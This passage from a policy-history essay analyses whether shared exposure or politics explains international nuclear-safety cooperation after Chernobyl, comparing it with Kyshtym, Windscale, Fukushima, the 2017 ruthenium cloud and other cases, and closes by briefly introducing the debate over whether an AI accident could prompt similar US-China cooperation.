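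Politburo records contain much about reputation and little about the safety of people abroad. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) shows that Gorbachev called for a quick government statement at the first full discussion of the accident, on 28 April. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested giving special information to friendly countries that bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should come first. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before, but nobody in the published excerpts proposed warning Sweden or Finland.

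In *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev (1986) noted that Gorbachev put lost production at 1.8 billion roubles and spending on the plant at about 2 billion. Gorbachev wanted to tell Warsaw Pact leaders honestly what had happened, because their countries were building nuclear plants to Soviet designs.

On 3 July 1986, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the accident had discredited Soviet science and technology. He asked for the draft resolution to cover informing the socialist countries, the IAEA and the world. "Openness would be a great victory for us," he said, according to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986). He also gave the practical reason that the West already knew the facts. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said foreign publications had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the government should lie to the IAEA.

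Soviet openness had limits. According to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), the head of the government's inquiry, Boris Shcherbina, told the same meeting about the fault in the control rods. His experts had also warned that an international inspection would lead other countries to shun the reactor. In Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation blamed the operators, and the IAEA's safety advisers did not describe the control rod fault until 1992.

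Western nuclear companies had little reason to object to the Soviet emphasis on human error. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they repeated it while trying to convince their own public that an accident like Chernobyl could not happen at home. In 1989, plant operators from both blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), partly because another accident anywhere could hurt them all.

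The Soviet government told foreigners more than it told its own people because foreigners could check. Inside the country, much stayed secret. On 8 May 1986 the health ministry approved a tenfold increase in the limits on the public's exposure to radiation. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, obtained the secret protocols only in 1991, as she recounts in an essay for the National Security Archive. If concern about people's exposure had been driving the new policy, the government would probably have been more open with those who had received the highest doses.

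Gorbachev's need to repair his reputation also supports the view that exposure mattered, because it arose after Swedish instruments detected the cloud. He argued for openness partly because secrecy would no longer work. The authorities had been so secretive about a similar but smaller accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 that Chernobyl's own director did not learn of it, as he told the Politburo in July 1986. In an interview with WhoWhatWhy, the historian Serhii Plokhy said that Gorbachev's policy of openness was not yet in place when Chernobyl exploded. Both the leader and the visibility of the accident had changed since 1975, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

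American officials had political reasons for restraint that did not depend on fallout reaching the United States. Jack Matlock, of the National Security Council staff, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco" but advised the White House not to exploit it too much. He thought this could backfire with the European public and push Gorbachev into a corner in arms negotiations, according to the National Security Archive.

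### Scientists who already worked together

Soviet and Western nuclear scientists had ties decades before Chernobyl. An American team toured Soviet atomic installations in 1959. In 1964 the two governments agreed to cooperate on desalinating seawater, including with nuclear energy. The following spring, the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Leipunsky described the BN-350 at a conference in Detroit. The reactor was planned for the shore of the Caspian Sea and would produce both electricity and fresh water.

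The BN-350 was a breeder, a reactor that can make more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. Soviet scientists exchanged visits with specialists from the United States and France, which were also developing breeders, and by 1969 they had held a seminar with the French on the technology. Plutonium can also be used in bombs, so working with the other bloc on breeders was sensitive, but the Americans and the French already had bombs. Over time, Moscow came to care less about which alliance a country belonged to and more about whether it already had nuclear weapons.

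The IAEA gave these contacts a permanent forum. American diplomats had hoped that a strong agency would draw the Soviet Union into efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and according to an NRC history, it did. *Programs to Improve Nuclear Power Safety Around the World* credits the agency with doing much to develop an East-West dialogue on plant safety. A Finnish plant also combined Soviet reactors with Western automatic controls, and the Soviet scientist Valery Legasov told the Politburo in July 1986 that experts from many countries had recently ranked it the best in the world.

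Such ties help explain why government experts could draft two treaties in less than four weeks. Fallout could give governments a reason to negotiate, but it could not supply the meeting place, common technical vocabulary and IAEA guidelines that the experts already had.

Yet these ties between scientists had existed for decades without producing a worldwide duty to report accidents. They also depended on politics. In 1962 a planned high-level American visit fell through after crises over a spy plane, Cuba and Berlin, and the exchanges on reactor safety stopped again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If contacts between scientists had been enough to make governments cooperate, they should have survived these quarrels better.

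Existing ties had also largely bypassed the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded. It grew out of reactors that made plutonium for Soviet weapons, and for that reason Moscow did not export it to Eastern Europe, according to Van Oudenaren (2001) in *The Limits of Conditionality*. At the July meeting, the party official Vladimir Dolgikh complained about the extreme secrecy of the ministry responsible for the design. Years of cooperation on breeder reactors and desalination had given Western engineers little chance to find the RBMK's faults or press for repairs.

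### Who paid for safer reactors, and when

The Soviet government made the first repairs itself. The measures the Politburo heard about in July 1986 included extra neutron absorbers in the core and more highly enriched fuel. They made the reactors safer but less economical. The inquiry also recommended that the country finish six RBMKs under construction and start no more. A senior energy official said the oldest units at Smolensk, Kursk and Leningrad would have to close, but Gorbachev dismissed that as not serious.

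Van Oudenaren writes that Western governments had little direct part in this until communism collapsed. Inspectors then found alarming conditions. In 1991 an IAEA team at Kozloduy, a Bulgarian plant with Soviet-designed reactors, reported poor working practices and incomplete operating procedures, and the agency told the government that keeping the reactors running in that state was imprudent. *Nuclear Power in Eastern and Central Europe* (Myers 1993), a paper for the Canadian parliament, likewise credits the break-up of the Soviet Union with opening the region to closer scrutiny.

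By 1991 the West had more access to these reactors and Eastern governments were more willing to accept help, but the danger the reactors posed to the West had not suddenly increased. The timing therefore favours the political explanation. Gorbachev (2006) wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse. If he was right, the accident also helped to open the plants, but by weakening the Soviet state rather than by giving the two sides a common interest.

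At their Munich summit in July 1992, the G7 leaders offered a programme to improve the safety of Soviet-designed nuclear plants. The G7's *Economic Declaration* (1992) said that each state was responsible for its own plants, but promised support for urgent repairs and backed a common fund. In the longer term, the programme would consider closing the less safe plants and replacing their electricity. Western experts considered the RBMK and the oldest Soviet pressurised-water design especially dangerous, and planned cheap repairs to both, followed by closure.

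Germany pushed hardest, with Chancellor Helmut Kohl wanting a 700-million-dollar programme, The Independent reported, while the United States and Japan hesitated over the common fund. Time's *Money for Red Nukes* put the opening contributions at 75 million dollars, all but 14 million of it from Germany and France. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported a G7 pledge of 100 million dollars, after earlier promises of 270 million from the European Community and about the same from the Scandinavian countries.

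This pattern fits the exposure argument well, because neighbours were paying for someone else's upgrade, as the earlier cost-sharing example suggested they might. The French president, François Mitterrand, made the point privately to Kohl during the summit, remarking that the plants were a long way from Japan and the United States, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Chancellor's Meeting with French President Mitterrand* (1992). Kohl thought distance gave those countries a false sense of safety, since the effects of an accident in Bulgaria or Ukraine would reach America too.

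Business interests also played a part. A European official told The Independent that aid for reactors was about conquering markets, except for the Germans, who were "really genuinely scared". Either fear or commercial interest could explain France's contribution, since France was closer to the plants than Japan or the United States but also had a large nuclear industry with services to sell.

The fund opened in 1993 as the Nuclear Safety Account, under the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a bank recently set up by governments to help former communist countries. By the end of 2023 it had received more than €440 million, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*. Its donors eventually included the United States, Japan, Russia and Ukraine. A separate fund paid for a new cover over Chernobyl's ruined reactor. According to EU4Moldova, an EU information site, the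 bank had managed close to €2 billion from donors through the two funds by 2021. Most of it went towards containing the wreck and handling waste at Chernobyl, rather than making working reactors safer.

### Promises to close reactors

Western governments often asked for reactor closures in return for money. In June 1993 Bulgaria became the first country to accept this condition. The Nuclear Safety Account provided 24 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) for the Kozloduy plant, and the government promised to close the plant's two oldest reactors by the end of 1997 and the next two a year later.

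Bulgaria did not keep the promise. Kozloduy supplied 45.5 per cent of the country's electricity in 1994. The state power company said the short-term upgrades cost 125.1 million ECU, of which it paid 57.8 million. After spending that much, it did not want to close the reactors within four years. By 1995 Bulgarian officials were talking about running some of them until 2010 or later, and one commentator called the agreement "an act of national nihilism".

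Darst's *Smokestack Diplomacy* (2001), a study of nuclear safety, air pollution and pollution of the Baltic, found that enthusiasm for East-West cooperation was greatest in the late 1980s, before the Cold War ended. Darst's explanation is that Eastern governments used Western worries for their own purposes, the Soviet leadership to look cooperative and its successors to get money.

According to Darst, aid also created bad incentives. A government could put off repairs because it expected richer countries to pay for them, or use aid to modernise a plant that it might otherwise have closed. It could even threaten to prolong the danger. Ukraine said it would run Chernobyl's remaining reactors until the West paid for other sources of energy, and the last of them closed only in December 2000. Darst considers such blackmail rare because it works only when many conditions are met, including that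 the paying country fears the danger. Even this argument about money therefore depends partly on exposure to the danger.

Membership of the European Union proved a stronger incentive than aid. From 1998, Van Oudenaren writes, the EU demanded specific steps towards closure from countries that wanted to join. Bulgaria shut Kozloduy's two oldest reactors around the start of 2003 and the next two in 2006, just before it joined. Lithuania closed one of its two RBMKs at Ignalina at the end of 2004 and the other at the end of 2009, and Slovakia agreed to close two old reactors at Bohunice, according to Novinite, a Bulgarian news site. From 2001 the EBRD ran funds to help all three countries dismantle these reactors (EBRD).

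Russia was not trying to join. In 1993 it accepted aid with safety conditions attached but soon broke them, because the aid was too small relative to its needs to give donors much leverage. US congressional auditors counted 58 Soviet-designed reactors of serious concern in the region in 1994 (GAO, *Nuclear Safety*) and 59 in 2000 (GAO, *Safety of Soviet-Designed Reactors*).

Sixteen RBMKs were operating when the Soviet Union broke up, eleven of them in Russia. Every RBMK outside Russia has since closed, but seven in Russia still run with safety upgrades, according to Hinderstein (2026). Two are at the Leningrad plant, two at Kursk and three at Smolensk. Fallout from Smolensk could reach the EU just as fallout from Ignalina could have, so Ignalina closed and Smolensk stayed open mainly because the West could offer Lithuania more in return for closure than it could offer Russia.

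### Where cooperation cost something

Trade divided Europe within weeks of the accident. In May 1986 the European Community banned fresh food from the Soviet Union, five of its allies and Yugoslavia, but exempted East Germany. The Community had long treated trade between the two German states as internal German trade, and West Germany wanted to protect that arrangement. At the end of the month the Community replaced the ban with limits on radioactive caesium in imported food.

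The ban is consistent with a real fear of fallout, since a government worried about contaminated food has good reason to stop imports until it can test them. The exemption is harder to explain by that fear, because the ban's coverage followed a political arrangement. The common danger also did not lead the Community to share the losses with farmers in the East.

The Soviet Union also did not pay for the damage abroad, and no government brought a formal claim against it. The European Parliament called on Moscow to compensate Western farmers, the West German government demanded payment, and an Italian farmer sued in an Italian court for 730 dollars, according to Malone. The US state of Oregon said it would bill Moscow 73,000 dollars for radiation tests.

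States had legal precedents to cite. Besides the smelter case, Malone cites a 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to two British warships that struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. A state downwind of Chernobyl could have made a similar argument about Moscow's silence. But the Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main treaties on nuclear liability, and no country could take it to court without its consent.

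Governments also had reasons not to set a precedent. Britain, for example, hesitated over acid rain, and any country with reactors could one day face the same kind of claim. Mutual vulnerability may have helped to keep governments quiet about liability while making them more willing to report accidents. That would not explain why Austria, which had no working reactor, brought no claim even though its farmers urged it to sue. Poor prospects in court and the wish for good relations with Moscow seem more likely reasons.

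In June 1994, states meeting in Vienna adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which finally put reactor safety itself into a treaty. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each member must keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, and must report on the safety of its plants at meetings held at least every three years. Other members can question a report but cannot punish a country for a bad one.

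The convention requires members to make all reasonably practicable improvements to existing plants. If a plant cannot be made adequately safe, the member should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its other energy sources and the social and economic effects when choosing the date. A government in Bulgaria's position could use that clause to justify a long delay. Austria had asked in 1986 for binding standards that international experts could verify, and it still did not have them in 1994.

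Van Oudenaren notes that all the countries running Soviet-built reactors eventually joined. Weak duties made that easier. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory would predict similarly weak duties, since the countries with the most dangerous reactors faced the largest bills. The weak duties therefore do not disprove the exposure argument, but they limit how much it can explain.

### What each explanation predicts

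Both explanations fit much of what happened after Chernobyl, so they are hard to tell apart from that accident alone. Their predictions differ more clearly for other situations.

| Situation | If shared exposure matters most | If politics, money and ties matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout reaches other countries from a state whose leaders want secrecy and have poor relations abroad | Governments still agree on new rules | The state denies or plays down the accident, and little follows |
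| A serious accident does almost no harm abroad | Other governments see little need for new rules | New rules can follow if leaders want a better reputation, foreign help or public trust in the industry |
| Relations worsen while the reactors keep running | Work on safety continues, because the danger remains | Work on safety stops or shrinks |
| Someone must pay for repairs | The countries most likely to receive the fallout pay most | The countries with the most to sell or gain politically pay most |

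The break in safety exchanges after 1979 supports the political prediction about worsening relations, although few Western governments felt threatened by Soviet reactors at the time. Germany's leading role in 1992 supports the exposure prediction about who pays. Chernobyl does not help us decide between the predictions in the first two rows, because heavy fallout reached other countries and the Soviet leader also had his own reasons to cooperate. To test those predictions, we would need accidents where only one of these conditions was present.

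## What other nuclear accidents say about the cause

The Soviet Union had a very large nuclear accident before Chernobyl and told no other government. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a small town nearby. The mapped fallout lay inside the Soviet Union, so foreign governments had no contamination of their own to explain, and Moscow did not admit the explosion until 1989.

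### Kyshtym and Windscale, 1957

The tank's cooling system had failed, and the waste heated up until it exploded. The explosion released 740 PBq of mixed radioactive substances, according to *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007), a bulletin from Norway's radiation protection authority. About 90 per cent fell within five kilometres, and the wind carried the rest north-north-east in a strip some 300 kilometres long. The authorities evacuated about 10,700 people over 22 months. Only 0.03 PBq of what left the site was caesium-137, compared with 85 PBq at Chernobyl.

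Local newspapers said the strange colours in the sky were polar lights, and officials gave villagers no reason for the evacuations. Thomas Rabl (2012), in an article for the Environment & Society Portal, writes that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs. He says the US government kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and to avoid questions about its own plutonium site at Hanford. The public first heard some of the facts in 1976 from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist who had emigrated.

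The CIA's secret memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978) partly supports Rabl. It advised the director against releasing an unclassified account because the agency might "get caught in the middle" of Americans' arguments about reactor safety and waste storage. But it also called a massive explosion in a nuclear waste store "a scientifically incredible event". Such an explosion had in fact occurred, so at least some of the agency's experts understood the accident less well than Rabl suggests.

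When a Soviet deputy minister finally confirmed the explosion, the state news agency said it had been kept secret because Mayak was a military plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The accident led to no international rule. Both explanations predict this, since there was neither harm abroad nor a leader who wanted openness. But the two superpowers did share an interest in protecting the reputation of nuclear energy, which gave both a reason to say nothing about Kyshtym.

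Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its own bombs. The authorities disposed of milk from about 500 square kilometres. *On the occurrence of radioactive fallout over Norway* (Bergan, Dowdall and Selnæs, 2008) describes how the cloud passed over south-east England and then turned north on 14 October. Norway's defence research institute was already monitoring fallout. Iodine levels over the nearest parts of the continent were about a tenth of those over England. Fifty years later, scientists re-examined the weather and the fallout and doubled the estimate of the release, according to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007).

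Britain admitted the fire at once and within a week announced an inquiry, which interviewed 37 people and finished on 26 October (the republished *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*). But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report secret for decades (EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*). It became public in January 1988. Macmillan was trying to restore nuclear weapons cooperation with the United States and feared the report would damage Britain's standing there.

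Windscale put a little fallout on friendly countries, which could detect it and knew where it came from, but no international rule followed. On the exposure argument, this was because the fallout did so little harm abroad. Windscale is not a clean test of that argument, because the IAEA was only about ten weeks old and could hardly have drafted a treaty anyway.

### Cosmos 954 and Three Mile Island

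In January 1978 the Soviet naval satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered pieces of its small nuclear reactor over northern Canada. American trackers had watched the orbit decay, so nobody doubted whose satellite it was. Canadian and American teams searched about 124,000 square kilometres for debris, which cost Canada nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given it no warning.

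The 1972 convention on liability for space objects already covered this kind of damage. It requires the launching state to pay for harm on the ground even if it was not at fault. Canada claimed about 6 million dollars, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million, without admitting liability. East-West relations were at their worst in years, after the invasion of Afghanistan and a Western boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The Soviet leadership had no new policy of openness, yet it paid a rival's ally. Five years later, a far more open leadership paid nothing for Chernobyl, where the bill was enormous and no treaty applied.

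New rules on nuclear power in space came slowly. The Soviet Union resumed launching reactor-powered satellites in 1980, and the United Nations General Assembly did not adopt principles for their use until 1992. The principles, which are not binding, ask states to warn others when such a satellite is about to fall.

The Three Mile Island accident had almost no effect outside the United States. On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes melted part of a reactor core at the Pennsylvania plant. The reactor released very little radioactive material, but around 140,000 people left the area. The US government shared its regulator's reports with many other countries, and France and the Netherlands sent observers.

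The measures that followed were voluntary. The American industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants, which became the model for WANO after Chernobyl. From 1982, the IAEA sent teams to review the safety of plants in countries that asked. In January 1984, the agency issued guidelines on how countries could help each other in a nuclear emergency. A year later, it added guidelines for releases that might cross a border, covering which events to report and what to tell neighbouring countries.

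These two sets of guidelines covered much the same ground as the two treaties of 1986, but they did not lead Moscow to warn Poland or Sweden. In January 1985 governments accepted only advice on the subject, while in the summer of 1986 they accepted binding duties through the same agency. Gorbachev came to power between the two dates, which could explain the Soviet change but not the Western one, because Reagan, Thatcher and Kohl were in office throughout. Chernobyl is the obvious reason their governments wanted more in 1986 than in 1985, and this is probably the best evidence for the exposure argument in any of these cases.

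### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated level 7, the highest level on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Liberatore's *Learning from Chornobyl?* recounts that Japan's prime minister declared an emergency and ordered evacuations the same day. The IAEA activated the alert system that the 1986 treaties had created. Liberatore adds that the fallout on land stayed within Japan, while contaminated water spread across the Pacific.

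Most of the conditions in the political explanation were present for Fukushima: an open government, good relations with the countries best able to help, and long-established institutions. In September 2011 the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan covering 12 areas of safety, but it was voluntary. European countries also tested whether their reactors could survive extreme events and had experts from other countries review the results.

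Switzerland wanted to go further and proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. New plants would have to be built to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and the same aim would guide improvements to existing plants. In February 2015 the members met in Vienna, failed to agree on the amendment and instead adopted a non-binding declaration that repeated much of the Swiss aim.

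The United States and Russia both opposed the amendment, although they were in bitter dispute over Ukraine at the time. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave members under different rules. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta would call both countries draggers, because Fukushima had hardly affected them and they had many older reactors that might have needed expensive work. The European Union, however, had put a similar objective into binding law for its members in 2014. Those countries are close to one another's reactors and already had common institutions to enforce such a law.

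Fukushima led to no treaty, but this only partly supports the exposure argument. The easy and obvious duties, to report an accident and offer help, had existed since 1986, and Japan had met the most urgent of them. The remaining proposals were the demanding ones that governments had also avoided in 1986.

Politics also affected how neighbours reacted to small amounts of radioactivity. In August 2023 Japan began releasing treated wastewater from the plant into the Pacific. The IAEA had judged the plan consistent with international safety standards, but China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the release began.

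### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106 in the air, at a few thousandths of a becquerel per cubic metre. The laboratory belonged to a network that European laboratories had set up after Chernobyl, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019). Within days, 27 other European countries had found ruthenium. The highest reading, about 0.15 becquerels per cubic metre, came from Romania. That level was harmless, but the Milan detectors can pick up amounts a million times smaller. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues note in *Source Localization of Ruthenium-106 Detections in Autumn 2017 Using Inverse Modelling* that stations built to detect secret nuclear tests also recorded the cloud, much as Swedish test-ban filters had recorded Chernobyl's fallout in 1986.

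The material was almost pure ruthenium, which narrowed down the possible sources. Ruthenium-106 comes from nuclear fission and has a half-life of about a year. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances with it, so the evidence pointed to a plant that separates the contents of used fuel. Doctors treat some eye tumours with ruthenium-106, but in quantities far too small to spread across a continent. A satellite burning up was another possibility until the IAEA established that none carrying ruthenium had come down.

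To locate the source, the French institute IRSN used inverse modelling, the method described in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*. A computer model uses weather records to calculate what each monitoring station would have measured if material had escaped from a particular place. The researchers adjust the amount and timing of the assumed release until the model matches the real measurements as closely as possible. They repeat this for many places to find the best match.

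The release was traced to somewhere between the river Volga and the Ural mountains in the last week of September. IRSN used 368 measurements from 28 countries to estimate its size at 0.1 to 0.3 PBq, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Germany's radiation protection office also thought the southern Urals were the most likely source, but could not rule out other parts of southern Russia.

Other measurements were consistent with this. Romania has several dozen stations that take readings several times a day, while most European stations take one a week. The Romanian stations recorded a short-lived cloud moving westward across the country between 29 September and 3 October. Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, had found ruthenium at two posts within 100 kilometres of Mayak, at 986 and 440 times the previous month's level. It called this "extremely high contamination" but said the data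 could not show where it came from.

Mayak was the obvious suspect because it reprocesses used nuclear fuel. In *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), Olivier Masson of IRSN, Georg Steinhauser and colleagues compiled 1,100 measurements of air and 200 of fallout. They concluded that the release came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. They also estimated that the fuel had left the reactor no more than two years earlier, because some stations had found traces of ruthenium-103, whose half-life is only 39 days. Once fuel leaves a reactor, the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days, so it falls by a factor of about 100,000 after two years and about ten billion after four.

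Plants normally wait at least four years before reprocessing spent fuel, because fresher fuel is much more radioactive. Mayak had a reason to hurry because it had agreed to make a very strong source of cerium-144, which has a half-life of 285 days, for SOX, a physics experiment in Italy. A French plant had turned the job down. Jonathan Link, a physicist once involved in the experiment, told Science News that essentially nobody had done this before. In December 2017 the leaders of SOX told their colleagues that "unexpected problems" had occurred at Mayak, and they cancelled the experiment two months later.

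The age estimate depended on the fuel coming from an ordinary power station. Fuel that had spent only a short time in a reactor, as in plutonium production for weapons, could look younger than it was. Hopp, Zok and colleagues tested this with an air filter from Vienna in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (2020). They measured the stable forms of ruthenium, whose proportions do not change with time. Plutonium builds up in power-station fuel and causes more than half of the fissions by the end of the fuel's life. It yields more of the heavier forms of ruthenium than uranium does. The ruthenium on the filter matched spent fuel from a VVER, a Soviet-designed civilian power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one type of VVER.

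Russia rejected these conclusions. Mayak said it had not separated ruthenium-106 from used fuel for many years, and its owner, the state corporation Rosatom, denied any incident at its sites. Michigan Public (2017) reported that a commission set up by Rosatom, whose mandate did not include finding the source, cleared Mayak by arguing that reprocessing plants do not release pure ruthenium. That argument is weak because reprocessing separates elements, and one can then escape alone.

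The Russian Academy of Sciences set up another commission, with foreign members, which met in Moscow in January and April 2018. IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) reports that the commission agreed at its first meeting that the release was large, that neither a medical source nor a satellite could explain it, and that it probably came from processing fuel about two years old. The commission could not agree on where the release happened. A French participant told Physics Today that all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region and the Russian members disagreed. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, asked whether measurements could be made on site and got no positive answer.

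The commission's Russian chairman, Leonid Bolshov, later returned to the satellite theory and pointed to low contamination in the soil around Mayak. The soil evidence against Mayak is thin. A French organisation found significant ruthenium in only one of eight samples taken near the plant, although that one lay along the cloud's likely path. There is strong evidence that the ruthenium came from a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. The evidence that the plant was Mayak is circumstantial but hard to rebut, because nobody has proposed another plant in the area that fits.

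The international system could do little without an admission. The IAEA said it could not draw conclusions about the location unless the state of origin reported the facts. It does not assign an INES rating until a government reports an event, so the release has none, although it probably belonged at level 4 or 5. ASN, France's nuclear regulator, pointed out in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had admitted to the release, although the 1986 convention required the country responsible to do so. A government could dispute that duty, since the convention covers only releases that could matter for safety in another state. Nobody abroad was in danger, although food within a few tens of kilometres of the source might have exceeded European limits.

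No new rule followed. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in June 2020, when Sweden and Finland detected traces of several reactor products. Every country that replied to the IAEA's enquiry said it knew of no event that could explain them, according to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020).

The ruthenium cloud rules out one simple version of the exposure argument, that a state will admit an accident and accept new duties once outsiders detect it. Radioactive material crossed many borders, and outsiders detected it within days and traced it within weeks, but the responsible state did neither. Unlike Chernobyl's cloud, however, this one did no harm abroad, and the government of the country it came from chose to deny it. Either difference could explain why so little happened. Other governments may also have seen no need for a new reporting treaty, since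 the problem was that a state had apparently ignored the existing one.

### Cooperation with Russia after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether cooperation over radiation could continue when relations collapsed but the reactors remained. By then, American and Russian scientists had spent almost 30 years studying the health of about 30,000 Mayak workers and more than 60,000 people living nearby. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how the US Department of Energy ended its funding, leaving the teams to finish five projects and publish the results. The research programme ended, but the scientists kept talking, and in May 2024 Americans and Russians presented their work together in Vienna.

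The clean-up of old Soviet submarines, reactors and waste suffered more. Until 2007, much of this work in the Arctic and the Far East depended on Western money. Digges (2025), of the environmental group Bellona, writes that the invasion ended nearly all international cooperation on the clean-up and that foreign governments can no longer see the condition of the sites. Bellona has long criticised Moscow's handling of nuclear waste, but if Digges is right, this lack of information would matter to Russia's Arctic neighbours, who are the most likely to be affected by any leak.

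In Ukraine the danger itself grew. Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on the first day of the invasion and held it for about five weeks, with some 300 workers and guards trapped inside. In February 2025 a Russian drone damaged the new cover over the ruined reactor, and repairs may cost at least 500 million euros. Russian forces have also occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, since March 2022. Liberatore reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has warned that none of the agency's basic conditions for nuclear safety is still fully met there.

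The shared danger from these risks was not enough to sustain cooperation. Russia put soldiers in the Zaporizhzhia plant even though a serious release there would expose Russia too. Western governments ended joint work on hazards that could reach them because they gave more weight to isolating Russia. The political explanation predicted this better than the shared-danger explanation did. Some cooperation continued, however. In September 2022 the IAEA posted a small team of experts at Zaporizhzhia, which required the consent of both Ukraine and the occupying Russians.

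### Comparing the cases

The table compares these accidents with Chernobyl. It omits the wartime cases because they concern cooperation that ended, rather than the response to an accident.

| Accident | Harm in other countries | How outsiders learned of it | Did the responsible state admit it? | International rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | None known | US intelligence, then an émigré scientist | Only in 1989 | None |
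| Windscale, 1957 | Slight fallout in northern Europe | British announcement and foreign monitoring | Yes, but full report secret until 1988 | None |
| Cosmos 954, 1978 | Radioactive debris and a costly search in Canada | US tracking | Yes, and paid without admitting liability | Voluntary UN principles, 1992 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | American reports | Yes | Voluntary IAEA guidelines, 1984–85 |
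| Chernobyl, 1986 | Heavy but uneven fallout across Europe | Swedish and other monitoring | Yes, after more than two days | Two binding treaties within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Little on land, contaminated water at sea | Japanese announcement | Yes, the same day | Voluntary action plan and declaration |
| Ruthenium-106, 2017 | None to health | European monitoring | No | None |

Chernobyl was the only one of these accidents to do serious harm in many other countries and the only one to lead quickly to binding rules, which supports the exposure argument. But not every treaty requires such harm. The liability convention that helped Canada predated Cosmos 954, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety came eight years after Chernobyl without another disaster to prompt it. Harm seems to matter most for how quickly governments agree to rules, and for getting them to accept as duties what they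 had treated as advice.

Research on warning events, meaning shocks that make a future danger vivid to governments, suggests that other conditions matter. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when people see a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. All three conditions were in place in 1986, when the IAEA already had its guidelines and Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree. Similar conditions preceded the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, but governments did not agree to limit them until 1987. By then researchers had found the hole over Antarctica, the United Nations had a negotiating forum, and a leading manufacturer had developed substitutes.

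COVID-19 challenges the exposure argument more than any reactor accident does. Almost every country suffered badly, and the World Health Organization already existed to bring governments together. Yet the pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate and does not include the United States. The United States and China quarrelled over whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, and no evidence settled the question as quickly as the Swedish filters had shown where the fallout came from. Widespread harm and an established institution were not enough when the cause remained in dispute and the leading powers distrusted each other.

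Comparing seven accidents with only one clear success cannot show which of Chernobyl's features mattered most, because several of those features appeared together only once. The cases are also not independent, since Three Mile Island led to the drafts for the 1986 conventions, and Chernobyl led to the network that detected the ruthenium. Historians can also choose only from the accidents they know about, and Kyshtym shows that even a very large one can stay hidden for decades if its fallout does not cross a border.

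Subject to those cautions, quick binding rules seem to need serious harm abroad, a source that others can identify, and duties light enough for the main powers to accept. Fukushima did little harm abroad, and the proposal that followed it was expensive. The ruthenium cloud had an identifiable source but did no harm. An established institution and ready-made proposals appear to help a great deal, although the IAEA was also available in 2011 and 2017 and was not enough on its own to produce a treaty.

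It is less clear whether the responsible government must also cooperate. In 1986 all the other conditions were present and the Soviet leader wanted an agreement, so the full set may be sufficient, though a single success cannot prove it. None of the seven accidents combined serious harm abroad with a lasting denial, so they cannot show what Europe's governments would have achieved if Moscow had kept denying responsibility despite the Swedish evidence in 1986, as it did despite the ruthenium evidence in 2017.

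## The arguments over whether AI gives rival states the same shared interest

In the nuclear cases, quick binding rules followed only when an accident did serious harm abroad and other governments could tell where it came from. Researchers disagree about whether an accident with advanced AI could have the same effect. Some think the United States and China already share enough danger to cooperate, others expect little cooperation before a disaster, and still others think AI is too unlike a reactor for Chernobyl to be a useful guide.

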